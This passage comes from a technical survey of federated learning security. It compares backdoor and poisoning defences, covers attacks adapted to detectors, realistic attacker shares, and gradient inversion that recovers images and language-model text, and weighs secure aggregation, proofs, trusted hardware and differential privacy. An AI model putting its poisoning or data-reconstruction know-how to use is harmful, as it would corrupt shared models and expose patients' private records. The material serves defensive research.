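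The type of non-IID data matters as well as the amount. In *Two Heads Are Better than One*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine existing defences and their own, GeminiGuard, on IID data and five kinds of non-IID data. Each round involved ten of 100 clients, and 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10 under some of these conditions. In the third column, a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, sets how many images of each class a client receives.

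| Defence | IID | Random class proportions | Two classes per client | Unequal dataset sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 8.9 | 11.1 | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| FLAME | 5.3 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 25.7 |
| FLDetector | 2.5 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 36.3 |
| GeminiGuard | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

FLDetector did better than FLTrust and FLAME on IID data and worse than both in every non-IID setting tested. Many defences have been tested on only one kind of non-IID data, which gives little evidence of how they would perform on other kinds.

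### Adding a second check

GeminiGuard combines two views of each client. The server first describes each client's model by its weights, its total cosine similarity to the other models and its total distance from them. It then clusters these descriptions, choosing the number of clusters from the data, and removes any client too far from every cluster centre. An honest minority can therefore pass this check if it forms its own cluster.

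The server then runs 50 samples of its own through each remaining model and records the activations of the hidden layers. It measures how much each model's activations differ from those of every other model. If $d_i$ is client $i$'s average difference, the client's weight in the final average is

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau d_i}\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau d_k}\right)}$$

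where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight falls as the difference grows. With $\tau = 1$, four clients with a difference of 0.5 and one with a difference of 1.0, the odd one out gets 8% of the weight instead of 20%. That would limit an attacker, but it would also limit the children's hospital.

In the backdoor tests on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and tweets, the attack success rate with GeminiGuard never exceeded 1.2%. The server's samples do not need to match the clients' data closely. When Lyu and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 samples with images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, the success rate of one attack rose by at most about 0.3 percentage points. They varied parts of each check but never removed a whole one, so the results don't show how much combining the checks helps. Lyu and colleagues also don't report a false positive rate.

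In 2025, Ding, Yang and Huang, in *FedDLAD*, tried to correct both kinds of mistake by re-examining the clients that a first check had trusted as well as those it had not. The first check scores each client by how weakly its model connects to its nearest neighbours and splits the clients into a trusted and an untrusted group. The next step looks at individual weights. For each weight, the server finds the first and third quartiles of the clients' changes, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and treats as normal any change between

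$$Q_1 - \mu(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad\text{and}\quad Q_3 + \mu(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

where $\mu$ sets the width of the range. It reverses the sign of any change outside the range, in both groups. Finally, it averages the trusted group's updates and "pardons" a limited number of untrusted clients whose updates point in the most similar direction.

Ding and colleagues tested the steps separately with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The table shows the attack success rate and then the accuracy, both as percentages, on non-IID data. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

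| Steps in use | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 96.3 / 87.0 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 50.0 / 73.3 |
| With sign reversal | 1.8 / 86.7 | 1.8 / 89.3 | 8.2 / 74.4 |
| With sign reversal and pardons | 3.5 / 87.7 | 0.5 / 90.4 | 4.7 / 76.2 |

On IID data the first check alone kept the attack success rate at or below 0.5%, but on non-IID data it was nearly useless. Almost all the protection there came from reversing signs, which does not identify attackers. The pardons raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, a rough estimate of how much the exclusions had lowered it. Ding and colleagues do not report how many of the pardoned clients were honest.

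Sign reversal may also harm honest outliers. Suppose the current weight is 0.50, four hospitals for adults propose changes of 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12, and a children's hospital proposes −0.40. With $\mu = 1.5$, a common choice, the normal range is 0.05 to 0.13, so the server turns −0.40 into +0.40. The altered update now points the same way as the others, so the children's hospital would qualify for a pardon even if the first check had flagged it. The new weight is 0.66, which is higher than any hospital proposed and further than before from the 0.10 that suits the children. In a real model only the outlying weights change sign, so the effect on a whole update would be less extreme. But Ding and colleagues report no results for individual clients, so the harm to unusual ones is unknown.

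Fang and colleagues' method, FoundationFL, instead narrows the spread of the updates. It finds the client whose update lies furthest from the extremes, adds several copies of that update to the round, and then applies the median or the trimmed mean. If the returned values are 0.10, 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62, the server would copy 0.58. This reduces attackers' influence, but the children's hospital loses influence too, because the copies outnumber its update.

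The results for older defences vary widely between these papers. With random class proportions on CIFAR-10 and 20% malicious clients, the attack success rate under FLAME was 78% in one of Ding and colleagues' tests and 10% to 27% in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different models, attacks and degrees of non-IID data. Each group also found that its own method did best overall.

### Attackers who know the detector

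Every detector relies on a measurable difference between malicious and honest updates, and an attacker who knows what it is can try to remove it. FLDetector relies on malicious clients being less consistent with their own past updates than honest clients are, and Khan and colleagues tested it against attackers who take that into account. The earlier draft of *Decoding FL Defenses* gives the error rates with 20% malicious clients for federated averaging and for FedSGD, a simpler method in which each client sends a single gradient per round instead of training for longer.

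| Dataset | FedSGD: attackers missed | FedSGD: honest clients flagged | Federated averaging: attackers missed | Federated averaging: honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST, FLDetector made no mistakes against an attack that wasn't designed for it, but it caught no attackers when the attack was. With FedSGD, it flagged 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 attackers, which was worse than having no detector. Even on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, where it caught two thirds of the attackers, about two thirds of the clients it flagged were honest.

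These figures may overstate the danger, because by default the attackers in the study know the honest clients' updates, which few real attackers would. Other defences may lose less when attackers adapt. When Lyu and colleagues tested GeminiGuard against attackers who knew how it worked, GeminiGuard greatly reduced the attackers' success. But developers have little incentive to find the best attack on their own method, so their tests are weaker evidence than tests by outsiders. Ding and colleagues did not test FedDLAD against attackers who knew all of its steps.

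Detection errors also affect how well the server can repair a poisoned model. FedRecover repairs the model after a detector has identified the attackers. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and flagged 30% of honest clients, the repaired FEMNIST model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% for a model that had never been attacked. A longer warm-up, in which clients recompute their updates, raised accuracy only to 70%.

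### How test design inflates results

Khan and colleagues identified six common weaknesses in the 50 papers and repeated some experiments to see how much each weakness mattered. Most of the repeats in the table use the trimmed mean as the defence, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Weakness | Share of papers | Effect in the repeated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST | About 30% | An attack lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
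| IID data | About 50% | Accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST fell from 80% to 59% as class proportions became more uneven |
| Slow training with FedSGD | About 40% | An attack on MNIST cut accuracy from 96% to 81% with FedSGD, but only from 98% to 96% with federated averaging |
| No cross-device test | 76% | An attack that did serious damage with 20% malicious clients had no effect below 2%, even with plain averaging |
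| Simple attacks | About 40% | On the most uneven Fashion-MNIST data, a stronger attack cut accuracy to 51% instead of 59% |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Overall accuracy hid large differences between clients and between classes |

Some test conditions make a defence appear more useful than it would be in practice. Easy data and simple attacks make it look stronger than it is. FLDetector's perfect scores on MNIST, for example, provide almost no evidence of how it would cope with real handwriting from different people. Slow training and a large share of attackers make the threat look worse, because the model suffers more without a defence. A single paper can have several of these weaknesses.

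The review is also limited, because Khan and colleagues repeated experiments with only three defences, of which FLDetector is the only detector, and most of their tests still use 20% malicious clients. They consider that share impractical in a very large federation. In their cross-device test, which uses posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, an attacker would need to control more than 60,000 devices to reach it.

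### How many clients are malicious

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, had already argued that research on untargeted attacks assumes far too many attackers. Earlier papers typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think a realistic share is at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device and keeping control of it.

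At those shares, most rounds contain no attacker. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients are malicious, only one round in 200 includes an attacker. With 5,000 clients per round, about two rounds in five would include one, but each attacker would send only one of the 5,000 updates.

They tested the argument on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of purchases. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most about five points. The figures for model poisoning by 0.01% of clients are less reassuring and not entirely consistent. The paper's introduction gives a fall from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, while its detailed results give a loss of about two points. On the purchase data, the introduction gives a fall from 85.4% to 76.4%. So the results don't really support using no defence.

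These results support norm bounding, a defense that needs very little computation. It shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length and then averages as usual. None of the attacks lowered accuracy by more than about one point against it at realistic shares of compromised clients. Because norm bounding excludes no clients, it also avoids the false alarms in the bottom rows of the base-rate table, where at least 98% of flagged clients are honest. For untargeted attacks on a very large federation, this is a strong case against excluding clients because a detector flagged them.

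Khan and colleagues' Stack Overflow result supports the same conclusion, but it is not fully independent evidence because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote both papers.

The argument depends on several conditions, including that the operator can keep out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume this, and say that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. Fang and colleagues instead allow for injected fake clients and assume only that most clients are honest. Where emulated phones can join freely, as in Cao and Gong's experiments, an attacker could control 10% of clients without breaking into any real device.

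The plausible share of attackers also depends on the size of the federation, because attackers pay for each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, but the 100 attackers in the example with 10,000 clients would cost only $2,500, plus the work of modifying and running the phones. A share of 1% is therefore implausible for Gboard but quite plausible for a small app.

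The study also leaves out backdoors and other targeted attacks, which do not need to affect the whole model. Their success depends on the attackers' share of the clients with relevant data, which can be much higher than their share of the federation. In Fung and colleagues' digit test, two attackers were enough because only one honest client had any 1s.

The percentages do not apply to cross-silo federations either. One compromised hospital out of ten is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to break into a bank or hospital and stay there, since such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained systems. They also found that data poisoning by the people whose records the organisations collect was ineffective, even with plain averaging. Neither point covers a contractor who labels most of one hospital's scans and plants a backdoor in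 them.

False alarms are also easier to handle there. With ten hospitals, one of them malicious, the detector from the base-rate example would flag an average of 0.95 attackers and 0.45 honest hospitals per round, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Someone can call a flagged hospital and ask whether it treats children or has changed its labelling contractor.

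## What model updates reveal, and how to check updates the server cannot read

To flag a hospital, the server has to read the hospital's update, which may expose the patients whose records went into it. This risk has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project ended without an extension. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* and argue that such decisions need better estimates of what an attacker can recover in practice.

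A server that never sees individual updates avoids the problem, but it also loses the information that nearly every client-side detector needs.

### Reconstructing samples from a gradient

Reconstruction is easiest in a layer that adds a constant, the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. When one sample trains such a layer, each weight's gradient is an error signal times the matching input, and the bias gradient is the error signal alone. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers the input. If the sample is (3, 5) and the error signal is 0.2, the weight gradients are (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2, so the division gives (3, 5).

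Suppose a second sample, (7, 1), has the same error signal. The gradients now add up to (2.0, 1.2) and 0.4, and the division gives (5, 3), an average that matches neither sample. Larger batches therefore give some protection.

Most networks are too deep for a simple division, so the attacker searches for the data instead. This is gradient inversion, and its usual objective is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x}\; D\big(\nabla L(x, y),\ \nabla L(x^*, y^*)\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

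Here $\nabla L(x^*, y^*)$ is the gradient that the client computed from its private samples $x^*$ and labels $y^*$, and $D$ measures how far that gradient is from the gradient of the attacker's guess $x$. The term $R$ penalises unrealistic guesses, such as images full of speckle, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker starts with random noise as the guess, computes its gradient, adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the client's, and repeats the last two steps thousands of times. The labels $y$ are often easy to work out beforehand. The server is well placed to do this because it already has the model.

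Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the inversion attack in 2019 on small networks, and others soon recovered larger images and whole batches. These results made inversion the standard argument against sharing updates, but many relied on simplified models or training conditions. According to Valadi and colleagues, the attack's core objective has hardly changed since, and later versions improved mostly by assuming a better-informed or more powerful attacker.

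### Images at realistic settings

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound on the reconstruction error. After enough search steps, the bound grows with the square root of the total number of image values in the batch. Increasing the image size from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels therefore multiplies the bound by seven, as does increasing the batch from one image to 49. The derivation assumes a much simpler search problem than neural networks present, but the paper's experiments showed the same trend.

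Real clients usually take several training steps before uploading, so the server sees only the combined change. Guo and colleagues tried to reconstruct CIFAR-100 images from such updates. When the attacker knew the client's training settings and could imitate them, the structural similarity between reconstruction and original was 0.30 to 0.53, where 1 means identical. An attacker who treated the whole update as a single gradient reached only 0.13 to 0.23. Guo and colleagues conclude that ordinary federated averaging resists this attack by itself, although a similarity of 0.5 still means that some information has leaked.

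Some attacks produce much sharper pictures by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. But when Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and kept the correct label, the generator still produced an image of the right kind of object. A convincing reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless it shows details that the generator could not have produced from the label alone.

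Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage, with one image per batch, one training step and a known label, but the attacker recovered a partly recognisable 224 × 224 image from only one of five modern image classifiers, Swin-T. That attack failed when the batch held a second image. Attacks also failed on three object detectors when they were trained in the normal way.

These results are less reassuring for hospitals because, as Valadi and colleagues point out, medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, like the set-ups that did leak. Their tests also used only one target image per setting and excluded attackers with a generator trained on similar data.

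An update can also include more than weights. Many image models keep running averages of their internal activations, and the latest batch typically makes up a tenth of each average. If the server sends out an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.3 after one step, the client's batch must have averaged 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used such figures to strengthen their attack.

Inversion is most dangerous early in training. *CENSOR* (2025), a defence against inversion, places most of the threat in the first few epochs, and Guo and colleagues found that a trained model's gradients are harder to invert because they resemble each other more. Unfortunately, GShield and the first autoencoder detector use individual updates from those early rounds to learn what is normal.

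All of this assumes a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer clients' data from their updates. A malicious server can learn far more by altering the model it sends out. In one test by Guo and colleagues, adding a layer at the front of the network let the server recover 60 of the 64 CIFAR-10 images in a single batch exactly. Clients can detect such changes if they inspect the model, so Guo and colleagues consider the attack impractical. That seems right for a group of hospitals with their own engineers, but on a phone, the operator that sends the model usually also writes the app that would have to inspect it.

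### Text from language models

Text used to seem safer than images from gradient inversion, because the attack searches for the training data by making small adjustments, which work better on pixels than on words. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argued that researchers had underestimated the threat to text for this reason, and attacks from 2026 support this.

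The newer attacks use the structure of the gradient. A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding. For one of the first weight matrices in the model, $W_Q$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

where the rows of $Z$ are the embeddings of the client's tokens and $Q$ is the layer's output. Each column of this gradient is a mixture of those embeddings. If the embeddings have 1,000 dimensions and the batch has 200 tokens, the columns cover at most 200 of the 1,000 dimensions. A token that the client used lies within that small region, while almost every other token in the vocabulary lies outside it. The attacker can therefore test the tokens one by one.

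The test fails if noise blurs the region or if the batch has so many tokens that they fill all the dimensions. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) handles noise by searching for embeddings close to the region instead of requiring an exact match. On a model that reads the whole text at once, it achieved a ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the original, of 60% with batches of up to 16 sequences. On a model that reads from left to right, its score stayed above 70% under mild privacy noise that reduced the previous best attack's score to almost nothing.

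The attack in *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets large batches. It assembles many candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would produce, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. It still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. Training only a small add-on to the model, known as LoRA, doesn't reliably protect the text either. In *MineGrad* (2026), the server reconstructed text almost perfectly from the LoRA gradients of 100 users.

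The main tests in *SOMP* and *TIGER* used the gradient of a single batch. Taking several local steps should make the attacks harder, as it does with images. Still, a hospital that trains a language model on doctors' notes has more reason to worry than one that trains a large classifier on high-resolution scans.

### Membership and identity

An attacker who already has someone's record needs much less information from an update. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine only whether the record was in the training data, which can be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

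For a single training step on $B$ samples, the update is proportional to the average of their gradients, $g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i g_i$. To test whether a record was in the batch, the attacker computes its gradient $h$ and takes the inner product $\langle g, h \rangle$. If different samples had orthogonal gradients, the result would be $\lVert h \rVert^2 / B$ for a record in the batch and zero for any other. Real gradients overlap, so the test makes mistakes. In a batch of four same-class images, Guo and colleagues found that each image's gradient had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more to the gradient of the whole batch, so the test could easily mistake another image of that class for a member.

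Updates can also identify who sent them. *Gradient-Leaks* (Orekondy, Oh and colleagues, 2018) showed that people take photographs and produce other data in characteristic ways, which are reflected in their updates. With a small amount of other data from the same people, an attacker could match anonymous updates to users about 20 to 175 times as often as by chance. FLDetector and FoolsGold also rely on these patterns when they compare a client's updates over time.

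This weakens a proposal in *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2021). A client would pass its update to another client, which either submits it or passes it on again, so that the server can read and check every update without learning who made it. Single-round detectors would still work, and the method adds no noise. But if an update's contents can identify the client, removing the sender's address does not make the update anonymous. Forwarding also does not stop a server from reconstructing a photograph of someone's face.

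### How secure aggregation hides updates

Secure aggregation instead hides the contents. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, the mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example, A and B share the mask 5.00, A and C share −2.00, and B and C share 3.10. The first client named in each pair adds the mask.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent to the server |
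|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.60 | +5.00 − 2.00 | 3.60 |
| B (honest) | 0.62 | −5.00 + 3.10 | −1.28 |
| C (attacker) | −1.40 | +2.00 − 3.10 | −2.50 |
| Sum | −0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the right total. It can't learn anything useful from the individual masked values, and here the most extreme one happens to come from an honest client. Real protocols use numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes each masked value look completely random.

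If B disconnected before sending its value, its masks would stay in the total and ruin it. The protocol in Google's 2017 paper *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* therefore has clients hold pieces of each other's secrets, so the remaining clients can help remove the leftover masks. With about a thousand clients each sending a million 16-bit values, clients send and receive 1.73 times as much data as they would without masking.

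When the server cannot read individual updates, it cannot compute an update's norm, reconstruction error or cosine similarity to other updates. It also cannot cluster the updates, take their median or trimmed mean, or compute FLDetector's predictions or FoolsGold's running total for each client. It can only check the sum of the updates, for example by comparing it with earlier rounds.

The total of the clients' updates may also leak training data. If eight clients each compute one gradient from 16 equally long sequences, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of 128, the largest size that Li and Li attacked. The attacker would not know which client a recovered sentence came from, though its content might make that obvious. Guo and colleagues describe LOKI, an attack in which a malicious server sends each client a differently altered model so that it can separate the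 clients' contributions within the total.

One compromise is to reveal totals of model updates for small, overlapping groups of clients, as FedGT does. Suppose nine clients are arranged in a three-by-three grid and the server learns the total for each row and each column. If only the second row and the third column look wrong, the client in both is the likely attacker. But each client is then hidden among three clients instead of nine, and attackers are harder to identify when there are several.

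### Checking what the server cannot see

Other methods verify some property of the updates while keeping them hidden, or move the check to a party that clients may trust more than the server.

| Method | What it can check | What still leaks | Poisoning that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a norm limit | The update is no longer than a fixed length | The total, and which clients failed | Harmful updates of ordinary length |
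| Two servers | Any rule they can compute jointly | Intermediate results such as distances; everything if the servers collude | Whatever the rule misses |
| Outside auditor | Direction and length compared with a trusted update | Every update, to both the server and the auditor | Updates that point roughly the same way as the trusted one |
| Trusted hardware | Any detector | The total and the flags; everything if someone breaks the hardware | Whatever the detector misses |

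The rule for checking updates should always be fixed and public. If the server could choose a new rule each round, it might test whether an update points in the same direction as the gradient of a particular patient's record, and so use the check for membership inference.

#### Proofs about the norm

In the first method, the client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client first sends a commitment, a value that binds it to one update without revealing that update. It then proves that the committed update is within the length limit. The server can add commitments together without opening them, so it can also confirm that the total it receives matches the updates the clients committed to.

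*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023) added such proofs to secure aggregation. It commits to every weight separately, which greatly increases the amount of data clients send. A commitment usually takes at least 32 bytes, while the weight itself takes two to four, so for a model with a million weights, each client must send more than 30 megabytes of commitments in each round.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) cut clients' communication more than 30-fold compared with earlier work. Its proofs added about 10% to the communication of secure aggregation alone, and a client needed less than 80 seconds of computation for 250,000 16-bit values. This computation time is acceptable for a hospital but demanding for a phone with a model of many millions of weights.

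*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) has clients help verify each other's updates. Each client splits its update into pieces and sends a different one to each of the other clients, and the group checks the pieces together without assembling them. The check can use various tests, such as a norm limit or a minimum cosine similarity to a public reference, which is similar to the test in FLTrust. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a round on MNIST took 2.4 seconds. However, traffic grows quickly with the number of clients, because each client sends a piece to every other client.

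A norm limit stops the crudest attacks. If a weight is currently 0.50 and the limit on its change is 0.15, nobody can submit −1.40. But four Sybils can each submit 0.35, and if four honest clients submit about 0.60, the average is 0.475, so the weight falls when it should have risen. A client with flipped labels also passes if its update has an ordinary norm. Lycklama and colleagues explain that backdoors aimed at rare inputs are especially hard to stop, because the model has to learn from the few clients that hold unusual data, and it is hard to distinguish the honest ones from the malicious ones.

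Even so, this limited check provides much of what a very large federation needs. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, norm bounding worked well against untargeted attacks and required little computation. These proofs let the server enforce it without reading any update.

#### Two servers

A client can also split its update between two servers run by different organisations. To send 0.60, it might give 7.25 to one server and −6.65 to the other. Each number is random by itself, but each server can add up its shares from all clients, and the two servers then combine only their totals. The servers can also multiply hidden numbers, but they have to exchange messages for each multiplication.

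*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses this to compute the distance between every pair of updates. One server sees the distances and decides which clients to keep, but neither server sees any client's update. The distances still reveal some information, such as which hospitals have similar patients.

The amount of computation depends on the rule. For 100 clients and a million weights, checking every update's norm takes about 100 million multiplications per round, while comparing all 4,950 pairs of updates takes about five billion. The method also requires that the two servers never pool their shares, which clients have no technical way to verify. That separation is more believable when two hospitals' IT departments or two competing companies run the servers than when two subsidiaries of one firm do.

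#### An outside auditor

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes outsourced auditing for a different problem, where the server has no clean data of its own. The server forwards every update to another organisation that has clean data. This auditor trains its own update on that data and, for each client, selects the 30% of weights that are largest or deviate most from those of other clients. It then scores and rescales the client's update as FLTrust does, except that the score uses only the selected weights, and returns the score and the rescaled update to the server.

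Unlike the proofs and the two-server method, this approach does not hide the updates. The server and the auditor both see every update, and either could try to invert them. Zhang and colleagues assume that both are honest and argue that legal rules and reputation will keep the auditor honest. The approach also transfers a lot of data. Their model has more than 20 million weights and they select 20 devices per round, so at four bytes per weight the server sends the auditor at least 1.6 gigabytes each round and receives as much back.

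In a test on CIFAR-10 with IID data, 70 of 100 devices were malicious and flipped the signs of some of the weights. Accuracy was 66.7% with FL-OA and 19.7% with plain averaging. The auditor's data came from the same dataset as the clients' data, and an outside company could rarely get such a close match.

The comparison with other defences is harder to interpret because FL-OA also changes how honest clients train, to make their updates more alike. Even without an attack, it reached 55.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the other defences reached 38% to 44%. The training changes also matter more than the choice of weights to audit. With half the devices sending random noise, removing the training changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.0% to 33.3%, while having the auditor compare all the weights lowered it only to 41.6%.

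The same attack on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 12.1 points for FL-OA and 12.0 points for AlignIns, a detector that needs no auditor. FL-OA lost less accuracy than AlignIns under the other two attacks. But Zhang and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, so a backdoor could have survived without affecting their results.

#### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment can run any of the detectors from earlier sections. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the approved program inside the hardware can read them, and the program releases only the total and a list of flagged clients. This takes much less computation than proofs or joint calculation by two servers. The environment can also run methods such as FLDetector that need stored updates, as long as the program keeps those updates encrypted.

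The hardware is supposed to protect the updates from the operator, but the operator usually has physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read memory traffic and extract the keys that such hardware uses to prove what code it runs. With those keys, an operator could fake the proof and read every update. Running the server in an independent company's data centre reduces that risk but adds another party that clients have to trust.

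A flag itself also leaks a little information. If the program flags one hospital in every round, the operator learns that the hospital's patients are unusual, even though it never sees the updates.

### Local differential privacy and room for poison

Clients can also protect themselves by adding noise before they upload, which requires no trust in the server. This is local differential privacy. A random procedure $M$ satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one sample and any possible upload $y$,

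$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') = y]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, one person's data can change the probability of any upload by a factor of at most 2.1. At $\varepsilon = 13$, the limit is about 442,000, which is hardly a guarantee. The protection also weakens with each upload. Under the simplest accounting, a client that wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 over 100 rounds must keep $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 per round, which requires a lot of noise. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues concluded that strong guarantees of this kind are incompatible with a reasonably accurate model.

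The server can still read each noisy upload, but the noise makes honest uploads differ so much that poisoned ones are harder to recognise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines three protocols. One of them, LDP-FL, for example, replaces every weight with one of two fixed values. If a weight can lie between −1 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.75, the client sends either 2.79 or −2.79. For a true weight of 0.60, it sends 2.79 with probability 61% and −2.79 with probability 39%, so the average over many clients comes out right.

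An attacker can always send −2.79. For this weight, the upload is then identical to those of the 39% of honest clients who send the same value. The noise also increases the attacker's influence. If 10% of the clients are malicious and send −2.79, they pull the average from 0.60 down to 0.26. Without the noise, but with the same limits on the weight, the lowest value they could send is −1, and the average would be 0.44.

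Norm checks can't flag poisoned updates here because every upload has the same norm. Testing each client's model on sample data doesn't work either, since a model built from two values per layer makes no sensible predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore tested robust aggregation, with 20 clients and nearly IID data. The attackers intercepted the honest uploads and shaped their own to stay within the range the aggregation rule would accept.

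Under Multi-Krum, three malicious clients raised the error above 60% in the two protocols that add noise during training, and four raised it to nearly 80%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.75, one or two malicious clients were enough for a highly effective attack. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was more robust on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where four or five malicious clients were needed to do serious damage, but on CIFAR-10 with a small network, one was enough to raise the error sharply.

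Much of this depends on what the attackers know. On Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, three malicious clients that simply trained to increase the error raised it from 22% to about 32%, while three that adapted to the defence pushed it above 50%, though few attackers could intercept every honest upload. Wang and colleagues measured only the model's error, so their results don't show how often a detector would miss an attacker. Part of the damage comes from the noise itself. LDP-FL was stable at $\varepsilon = 0.674$, but at 0.673 its error jumped to about 89%.

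If the server adds noise after averaging, as FLAME does, the noise doesn't hide attackers from the detector, but clients have to trust the server with their original updates.

### A limit on combining privacy and robustness

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that no clever algorithm can remove this conflict entirely. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ samples each, of which $f$ are malicious. Every honest client protects its samples with differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$, even from the server. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of any such method is at least on the order of

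$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n m^2} + \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m^2} + \frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from each other.

The first term comes from privacy alone. It grows with the size of the model, because every weight needs noise, and shrinks when clients have more samples, because each person's data is then easier to hide. The last term comes from robustness alone and formalises the problem of honest outliers. Attackers can hide in the differences between honest clients even if nobody adds noise. The middle term appears only when a federation requires both privacy and robustness, since attackers can then hide in the noise as well.

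With 100 clients holding 1,000 samples each, ten of them malicious, a million weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, the first term is 0.01, the second is 0.0000001 and the third is a tenth of $G^2$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 multiplies the first two by 100. The second term is this small only in the best possible case. If a rule compares updates only by their distance from each other, the noise in all million weights affects it at once, so its second term can be a million times larger. At $\varepsilon = 1$ that is 0.1, ten times the first term, which comes from privacy alone.

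Allouah and colleagues also found an aggregation rule that reaches the limit for a class of simple, bowl-shaped error functions. The rule selects the group of $n - f$ clients whose updates vary least in their most variable direction, which exposes attackers who all push the same way. This requires comparing every possible group, and with ten attackers among 100 clients there are about 17 trillion groups.

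## Finding anomalous samples in one client's dataset

A client can inspect its own samples without exposing them to anyone, so it avoids the conflict between privacy and robustness that limits the server. For example, a hospital that has bought labelled scans can look for poisoned ones before training, or train once, remove the suspicious scans and train again. Most of these methods come from machine learning on centralised data.

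### What a sample can reveal

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a contractor has labelled some pneumonia scans as healthy. The hospital can score each scan in several ways to find the mislabelled ones.

The simplest anomaly score for a sample $x$ with label $y$ is its distance from the class average, $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$, where $\mu_y$ is the average of all samples with label $y$. A scan mislabelled as healthy may lie far from the average healthy scan, but so may a healthy scan of an unusual patient.

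The hospital can also compare a scan's label with the labels of the most similar scans. If a scan is labelled "healthy" but nine of the ten scans most similar to it are labelled "pneumonia", its label is suspect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence of this kind against clean-label poisoned samples, whose nearest neighbours in the model's feature space have a different label.

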